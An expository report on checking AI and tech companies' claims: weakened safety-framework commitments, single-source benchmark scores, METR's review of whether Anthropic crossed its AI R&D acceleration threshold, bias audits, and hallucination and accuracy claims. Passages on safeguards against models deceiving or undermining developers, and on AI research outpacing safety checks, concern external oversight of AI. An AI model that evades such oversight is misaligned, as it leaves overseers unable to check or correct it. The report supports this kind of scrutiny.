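Zhu also examined whether changes strengthened or weakened commitments, this time including xAI. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Developers also added 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta, and including these in the total lowers the share to about 48%. Companies were silent or vague about 70% of the weakened, removed or moved commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones.

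Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up research "substantially", and gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example. The revised text refers only to "historical rates", so it no longer has a number to test against. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. OpenAI had promised to continue to enable outside research and government access to its models. The next version kept only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned the change.

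Weakening a commitment can be justified. A company may drop a test because it measured nothing useful, just as OpenAI would do well to rewrite the rule that made judges fail answers about CPR. Zhu counts changes by direction without judging their merits, and does not treat silence as evidence of concealment.

Zhu had a Claude model, made by Anthropic, code 710 commitments, then checked the doubtful cases. No other person coded any of them, and Zhu had also written the rules. Two other Claude models later coded a sample of 50. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether the company had announced them. Most of those disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced, which affects the strict rate. On the sample, the two models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, and Zhu's was 58%. The lenient rate depends more on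 how charitable the coder is. While rechecking, Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced, which alone lowers that rate by about 20 percentage points. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weaken them was more robust. On the sample, the two models put the share that weaken them at 77% and 78%, and Zhu put it at 85%.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require developers to explain revisions, but neither requires them to list every changed commitment. Zhu proposes adding that requirement. It would take developers little effort, since software can produce a marked-up copy automatically, but readers would still have to work out which edits matter.

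A company can also decide what a promise means when it has to keep it. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a US non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model deceiving or undermining its developers. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. If OpenAI's interpretation is right, it kept its promise. But readers of the framework couldn't have known which interpretation applied, and OpenAI itself judged how independently the model could work.

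### Test scores with only one source

Developers also publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, to show that they have tested a model and how well it did. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. The share reported only by the developer is smaller, because the collection includes scores from leaderboards that outsiders run.

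More than one party had reported on the other 1.8%, or roughly 900 combinations. Reuel and colleagues counted scores as divergent if they differed by more than 5%, and 7.2% of these combinations did. In a narrower set of 181 cases, where several organisations had reported results on the same measure, 94 diverged (52%). The first figure is probably so much lower because the parties in many of the 900 combinations reported measures that can't be compared. The 52% is therefore the better guide to how often two organisations get different results from what should be the same test, though it comes from a small and unrepresentative set.

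This doesn't mean half of published scores are wrong. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, and two runs of a model on a 100-question test can easily differ by that much. The organisations may also have set the model up differently, for example by allowing longer answers. Readers usually can't check, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 combinations that both developers and outsiders had reported, the outsiders had recorded 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers had recorded none.

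Independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks than for others. The developer was the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of "agentic" tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on its own. These benchmarks are mostly public, but when a company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in its safety framework, it also relies on internal tests and data that outsiders can't see.

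### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has twice reviewed what Anthropic says about one such threshold, and saw non-public information both times. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could let a company's models improve faster than anyone can check that they are safe.

The first review covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had come out since the model's release, including its own tests, but did not think the report's evidence was enough to support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about internal use of the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

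By August, whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold was a closer call. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the version of Anthropic's framework that took effect in July, the company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", although SiliconANGLE reported that the company also said it was less confident of this than before.

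The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that the company thought this figure more likely to be too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the overall speed-up had exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

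Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than two. But no one can measure the pace of research to within 0.03, and the statement omitted how close the company thought it was to the threshold.

METR also made its own estimate. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, along with figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or three times the earlier one.

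Their main calculation used a single index that combines many benchmarks, and found that Anthropic's models climbed it about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was. METR subjectively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

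Staff's own estimates would have been a poor substitute for this work. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Research may not speed up as much, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days still has to wait for the computers to run it, and many experiments lead nowhere.

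METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it worked from records that Anthropic supplied. The company could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

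The reason is plausible, since a description of what makes research faster would be valuable to a competitor. But the redactions cover some of the most important findings. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusion, although METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

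In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but The Next Web reported that the trust had not asked for one.

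## Fairness and accuracy claims compared with independent measurement

METR needed Anthropic's internal records to judge how fast the company's research was moving, but outsiders can check many fairness and accuracy claims without such access. Their results can still differ widely from a company's if the two tests use different cases or count different errors.

### How New York City measures bias in hiring software

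New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers in the city to use software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software on them. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

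The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 48 of 120 men (0.40) and 27 of 90 women (0.30), the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. For tools that give scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

US discrimination law has a rule of thumb, the "four-fifths rule", that a ratio below 0.8 calls for a closer look but doesn't prove discrimination. If the tool in the example treated men and women identically, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. Selecting three more women would have raised the ratio to 0.83. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

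### Why a missing audit proves little

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Eighteen employers (5%) had posted a bias audit, 13 (3%) had posted a notice that they used a hiring tool, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

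The other employers may not have broken the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets this definition. Two employers can use the same software on similar applicants, and only the one that gives the score more weight needs an audit.

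An employer without a published audit may not use this kind of tool, may use one but believe that the law doesn't cover it, or may have an audit that it chose not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are violating the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool wasn't covered.

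In the disclosure models described earlier, buyers can treat silence as a bad sign because they know that every seller has something to disclose. Job seekers don't know whether an employer has anything to disclose. Employers with poor results also have a strong reason to stay silent, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing it is $1,500 a day, or at most about $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit can cost much more.

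The students searched only four months after enforcement began. They covered mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so their results provide little evidence about shops or warehouses. The city relies on complaints to enforce the law, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published. In 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement as ineffective.

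### What a passing ratio leaves out

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the hiring tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that threshold, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas before the students began searching. This evidence is consistent with employers publishing only favourable audits, though Wright and colleagues can't prove that they do.

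Even an accurately reported ratio above 0.8 doesn't show whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that chose people at random would have a ratio close to 1, given enough applicants. If a company advertises its hiring software as "accurate and fair" and cites its audit, the audit supports only the fairness claim.

The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that screens out older or disabled applicants can still pass. Auditors may also leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on a few people is unreliable. The published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

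The ratio also may not describe the employer that publishes it, because the rules let employers that use the same vendor's tool pool their data. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women at one employer, and 20% of men and 40% of women at another, and all four groups are the same size. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 1. The 18 employers in the study had published only 13 different reports, because some had posted the same report as their vendor.

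### A promise of "zero bias" in face recognition

IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold face recognition software for home security systems that unlock when they recognise a resident. From late 2018 to early 2024 it promised "zero gender or racial bias" on its website. It also told business customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already tested versions of the software that IntelliVision submitted in 2019, 2022 and 2023. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, NIST found that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023 the software was not among the 100 best at avoiding false non-matches, where software fails to recognise the same person in two photos.

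Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that an IntelliVision algorithm ranked 74th and 95th in two categories of a different NIST test, in which software searches for one face among many. A company can usually find some ranking in which it does better, but even 74th place hardly supports a claim to be among the most accurate.

Almost any face recognition company would have had trouble supporting a claim of "zero bias". In 2019, NIST reported that false-match rates, which measure how often software mistakes two different people for the same person, often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. They were generally highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. At a front door, a false match could let a stranger in. False non-match rates usually varied by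 less than a factor of three, so a company could make its software look much fairer by reporting only those rates.

The FTC's complaint doesn't state how large IntelliVision's own gaps were. The commission also had to decide what "bias" meant. In a statement attached to the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote that bias could mean unequal error rates, but could also depend on whether the developers intended to discriminate or how hard they had worked to avoid disparities. Because IntelliVision had not specified a definition, Ferguson concluded that it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates.

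Under this approach, a company can't always avoid having its claim tested by using a vague word. The word "zero" made the claim absolute, and at least one reasonable meaning of "bias" could be measured.

IntelliVision had also claimed to train its software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. Altered copies of one face add less variety than images of different people, and that variety matters for recognising different groups.

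IntelliVision settled without a fine, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025. For 20 years, with some exceptions, the company may not claim that its software is accurate or unbiased without competent testing. It must also keep records of its tests, including the number of people in the images, any information it collected about their skin tone, and any results that contradict its claims.

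### Test data that resembles the training data

The students whose model Workado used had taken the standard precaution of testing it on data they had not used for training. Such a test can reveal that a model has only memorised its examples, but because the test data was also academic text, it could not show how the model would handle marketing copy.

AI programs write differently from one another, so Workado needed a separate test for each program named in its advertisements, including Claude, Bard and GPT-4. A buyer can catch this kind of error by asking what text the company used and who or what wrote it.

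According to the FTC, Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, which became final in August 2025, requires the company to email its customers about the settlement and to post a description of its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim about how well the product works. The description helps outsiders more than a ban on false claims alone would, because they can use it to check whether the test matched the way people use the product.

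### What counts as a hallucination

Companies that sell AI text generators often advertise a low rate of hallucinations, which are statements that the AI invented or that its sources don't support. The rate depends heavily on what the company counts.

LexisNexis, a legal research company, advertised that its AI tool gave "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In 2024 Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put more than 200 legal questions to that tool and to two from its rival Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, with the LexisNexis tool at the lower end and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool at the upper end.

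The advertisement and the test result can both be true, because a link can lead to a real court judgment that has nothing to do with the answer. LexisNexis replied that its promise covered the linked citations and did not mean that every answer would be perfect. Lawyers who read "100% hallucination-free" could easily have missed this distinction, and a judge won't excuse them for misstating the law just because the linked case is real.

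Thomson Reuters said its own tests, based on how customers use the Westlaw tool, found about 90% accuracy. The researchers deliberately included hard questions, some of which rested on false assumptions, so the failure rate they found is probably higher than a typical lawyer would see. Both companies have changed their tools since 2024, and these figures don't describe the current versions.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' hospital stays. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The two figures are equal, and both cover only the worst errors. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement over these claims in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). His office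 said that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product and that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate", but it did not publish its own rate.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the settlement carried no fine. The terms require Pieces to explain what its figures mean and how it calculates them, or to hire an independent auditor to support them, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement*.

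The disputed advertisements claimed a rate a hundred times lower than the company's own press release from August 2023 (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The release gave the rate as "<.001" in one place and "less than 0.1%" in another, which are equal because .001 is 0.1%. No public evidence shows whether the product improved that much or someone added a percent sign to ".001".

Verifying a severe error rate as low as one in 100,000 takes a lot of work. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of less than one in 100,000, they would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work, or more than 12 years for one full-time clinician. Pieces had generated over a million summaries by August 2023, enough for such a check, but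 checking a summary takes much more work than generating one. If software does most of the checking, the result depends on how many severe errors the software misses.

Published studies of medical AI use far smaller samples. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* reports that clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 AI-written sentences. At that rate, if errors occur independently, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one. The 1.47% includes minor errors, so it can't be compared with the rate Pieces advertised.

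epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports on a 2026 hospital pilot of AI-drafted summaries. Of 100 summaries with detailed safety feedback, one was rated likely to cause moderate harm and none severe harm. This is encouraging, but finding no severe errors in 100 summaries is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is 3,000 times the rate Pieces claimed.

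### A sepsis alert in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the patient-record software used in many US hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, based on three sites. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

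In 2021 Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system from December 2018 to October 2019. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, which they called "substantially worse" than Epic's figure, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

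Later tests produced similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the sepsis model, with a total cohort of 922,754, and estimated an AUROC of 0.65. The gap was much smaller for Epic's hospital readmission model, which had an AUROC of 0.70 in outside tests and 0.73 in Epic's own, so the problem seems specific to sepsis.

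Part of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used hospital billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical signs. One researcher said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but that billing codes were imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to their hospital, as Epic expects customers to do.

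The model's measured accuracy also depended on when it made its predictions. It used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, and doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect sepsis. An alert that arrives after the order may be correct but gives the doctor no new information. In a study of 77,000 adult patients, the model looked accurate only when the researchers counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside estimates of the first version's AUROC ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

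In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital trains on its own patients. It also replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Epic told researchers in early 2025 that this version had reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, so Epic's claim held up this time.

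The researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score. Even then, only a small share of the patients it flagged later developed sepsis.

| Health system | AUROC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 15% |
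| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 20% |

At MetroHealth, the model had a high AUROC but still produced mostly false alarms. In the test there, about 18 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, and the model flagged 11 of them. It also flagged 4% of the other 982, or about 39 people, so staff would receive about 50 alerts to find 11 real cases. Because sepsis is rare, even a small error rate among patients without it produces more false alarms than real ones.

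Epic advises hospitals to ignore its sepsis model's scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this left 70% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of those, or about 42% of all sepsis cases. The exclusion is reasonable for testing the model as Epic intends it to work, but a hospital manager who sees "60%" may not realise that the figure leaves out the sickest new arrivals.

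The second version also did better on timing. Its AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics or certain tests. The second version also beat the first at every site. But all four health systems had trained the model on their own patients beforehand, so the study can't show how well it works without local training. The study also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

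The AUROC still varied between hospitals, and it was higher at the two systems that included community or safety-net hospitals than at the two specialist centres. Patients at specialist centres tend to have more complicated illnesses and more often develop sepsis days after arrival, which is harder to predict. A hospital therefore can't assume that the model's performance on its own patients will match the average or a published result from another hospital. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model locally. They report that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

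## Spot checks

No regulator has the staff to test the sepsis model in every hospital or the label on every app. In a spot check, the checker chooses a sample and tests each item against the company's statement. The checker then publishes the results or makes the company correct its errors, and later repeats the check with a new sample.

Spot checks work like ticket inspections on a tram. Inspectors visit a few carriages, and passengers in the others buy tickets because theirs might be next. If the checker neither publishes results nor demands corrections, a company loses nothing by failing. If the checker never returns, the results soon apply only to an old version of the product.

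### How large a sample needs to be

Suppose a share *p* of the labels in an app store is false, and a checker draws *n* labels at random and tests each one perfectly. The chance that any one label is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So:

chance of catching at least one false label = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of labels are false, 20 draws give a 64% chance of catching at least one, and 59 draws give 95%.

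| Share of labels that are false | Draws needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of labels in the store hardly affects how many a checker needs to draw, unless the store is very small. A checker needs 59 draws whether the store has 10,000 apps or a million, but 45 are enough for a store with 100 labels, five of them false.

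The same formula shows that passing every test can prove little. If *n* tests turn up no failures, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large samples this is close to 3/*n*, the shortcut used earlier for hospital summaries. For 20 tests, the shortcut gives 15% and the exact formula about 14%. In *SpecEval*, each model answered 20 prompts per rule, so a model with a perfect score on a rule could still break it on about one prompt in seven.

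Both formulas assume that the draws are independent. The campaign group that tested ChatGPT in October 2026 asked the same 30 questions on each of four accounts. If all 120 answers had been safe, the plausible failure rate would have been at most 2.5%, provided the answers were independent. If the four accounts always gave the same answer to a given question, the test would have amounted to 30 draws, and the limit would have been 9.5%.

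Measuring a mismatch rate takes more work than finding one mismatch. If about 30% of labels are false, a checker must check roughly 320 randomly drawn labels to estimate that rate to within five percentage points.

### The chance of catching a particular company

A sample of 59 can show that a store has false labels and still leave nearly every developer with a false label undisturbed. For a single company, what matters is the detection probability, the chance that someone finds out its false statement:

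detection probability = chance that the checker picks the company × chance that the check finds the fault

If a store with 10,000 apps tests 59 of them a year, each app has a 0.59% chance of selection. *Lalaine*'s software caught about 61% of the mismatches that people found by hand. With a similar tool, the store would have about a 0.36% chance of catching a particular false label each year, and only a 3.5% chance over ten years. If 5% of the store's labels are false, it has an 84% chance of finding at least one in the first year, but any one of those developers can expect to go undetected for decades. A detection probability this low deters companies only if the penalty is very large.

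Doubling either the share of companies checked or the share of violations the test catches doubles the detection probability, so the checker should make the cheaper improvement first. Repeating a weak test helps less than the formula suggests, because the test may miss the same violation every time. If an app sends undeclared data only after the user logs in, and the testing software can't log in, the app will pass every year.

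### One city, two counts

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, offers a rare measurement of the second factor, the chance that a check finds the fault. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 problems, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

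If all 17 potential violations the auditors identified are real, the department caught about 6% of the violations it could have found. At that rate, it would need to check about 1,000 randomly chosen employers to have a 95% chance of catching a violation that 5% of employers commit, compared with 59 if it missed nothing. But 17 out of 32 is not the share of employers that broke the law, because the violations are only potential and one company can account for several. Even if half of the 17 were mistaken, the department would have missed most of the rest.

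The department's reviewers could have done better by using its formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and consulting the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but they did neither. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the state auditors' findings concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors who made them, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. An inspector who looks only for a summary on the employer's website will miss most of these problems. The Comptroller's staff in effect did a back-check, which is a second measurement of a sample that someone else has already reported on.

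Neither count covers employers that posted nothing. The department took its 32 companies from Cornell University's and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of published bias audits. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit report they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44, with audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some of the other companies may not use any tool the law covers. But neither the city nor the state would have looked at an employer that avoided the law by posting nothing.

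### Why complaints found so little

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Part of the reason was that complaints were hard to make. When the state auditors made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's public information line, 75% never reached the department. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and told one to take the complaint to the employer. Most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring software. The department's website did not specifically explain how to complain about these tools.

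Even a perfect phone line would probably have brought in few cases. A rejected applicant doesn't know that software scored the application unless the employer sends the notice that the law requires, and an employer that is breaking the law may not send it. The applicant also can't calculate an impact ratio, because that requires everyone else's results. Complaints work well when customers can see the fault, such as a parcel that never arrives, but people affected by a biased score or by data leaving their phones usually have nothing to report.

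The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources explained its reliance on complaints. The first point is a weak defence, because an agency that waits for complaints would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to research why so few people complain, and it did not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the auditors found.

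### Do inspections change what companies do?

The best evidence comes from factories and other workplaces, where researchers have been able to compare inspected sites with similar uninspected ones.

California's safety inspectors chose some workplaces at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not inspected. Because the selection was random, the inspectors' suspicions can't explain later differences between the groups. In testimony to a US House committee, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or company survival.

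The 9% figure measures the effect of an inspection on the inspected workplace. If the other 409 workplaces also became more careful because they feared a visit, the true benefit is larger.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a second experiment, which found a much smaller effect. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate for one group of plants, and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. Those plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more than before.

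The regulator's inspectors already chose which plants to visit. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra visits therefore often went to plants the regulator had considered low priorities, and they found fewer extreme polluters than its usual visits did. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment's data to model how the regulator chooses plants. In their simulations, the regulator's targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio depends on the model's assumption that the regulator tries to reduce pollution as much as it can.

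The two studies are more compatible than they seem, because the California study compared an inspection with none, while the Gujarat study added random inspections to a system that was already visiting the worst plants. The harms also differ. Companies gain more from preventing injuries than from cutting smoke, as with Responsible Care, which reduced accidents but not pollution. A false privacy label is more like smoke, because it harms the user and the developer may earn money from the undeclared data. Checking labels would probably achieve little unless failing had consequences.

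The Gujarat result supports letting inspectors choose which companies to check only where they know something about those companies. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. New York's department had far less information, since it received few complaints and did no routine monitoring.

### Combining random and targeted checks

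A targeted sample catches more false statements than a random one, but it can't show how common they are.

Suppose an app store has 1,000 labels, of which 100 belong to apps that contain advertising code. If 40% of those 100 labels are false, along with 5% of the other 900, the store has 40 + 45 = 85 false labels, a rate of 8.5%. It has enough staff to check 100 labels.

- If it draws all 100 at random, it will find eight or nine false labels.
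- If it checks only the apps with advertising code, it will find 40, but the other developers will learn that no one is going to check them.
- If it draws 60 from the apps with advertising code and 40 from the rest, it will find about 24 + 2 = 26.

With the mixed sample, the raw failure rate is 26%. To estimate the rate for the whole store, the checker weights each group by its size: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%. This estimate is rough, because one more false label among the 40 from the larger group would raise it by more than two points. But every developer might be checked, and most of the effort goes where false labels are most common.

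The store needs a signal that is easy to check to form the groups. It could use the presence of advertising code or a contradiction within the label, such as a device ID that the developer declares "not linked" to the user. US federal workplace inspectors use reported injuries. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a federal programme that targets workplaces with two to four times the national average injury rate, which the California researchers later studied in a randomised trial. An agency that chooses at random which workplaces to inspect within a high-risk group can keep measuring whether its inspections work.

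A signal can also lose its value once companies learn what it is. If a store checks every app that declares "Data Not Collected", developers can avoid that check by declaring one harmless item. The random part of the sample protects against this, since developers can't avoid random selection by changing a label.

### Checks that companies can see coming

The US Clean Air Act requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below a national limit. To save money, many monitoring sites measure the air on only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates for the whole year in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to examine pollution on the other five days.

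Between 2001 and 2013, the air near 1,193 such sites held 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% in counties whose pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and it disappeared in counties far below the limit.

Zou did not assign the schedules, so this is a natural experiment, but other explanations are hard to defend. Weather does not follow a six-day cycle, and Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day or sites that measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a site on the six-day schedule closed, the gap around it disappeared because pollution rose on what had been the monitored days.

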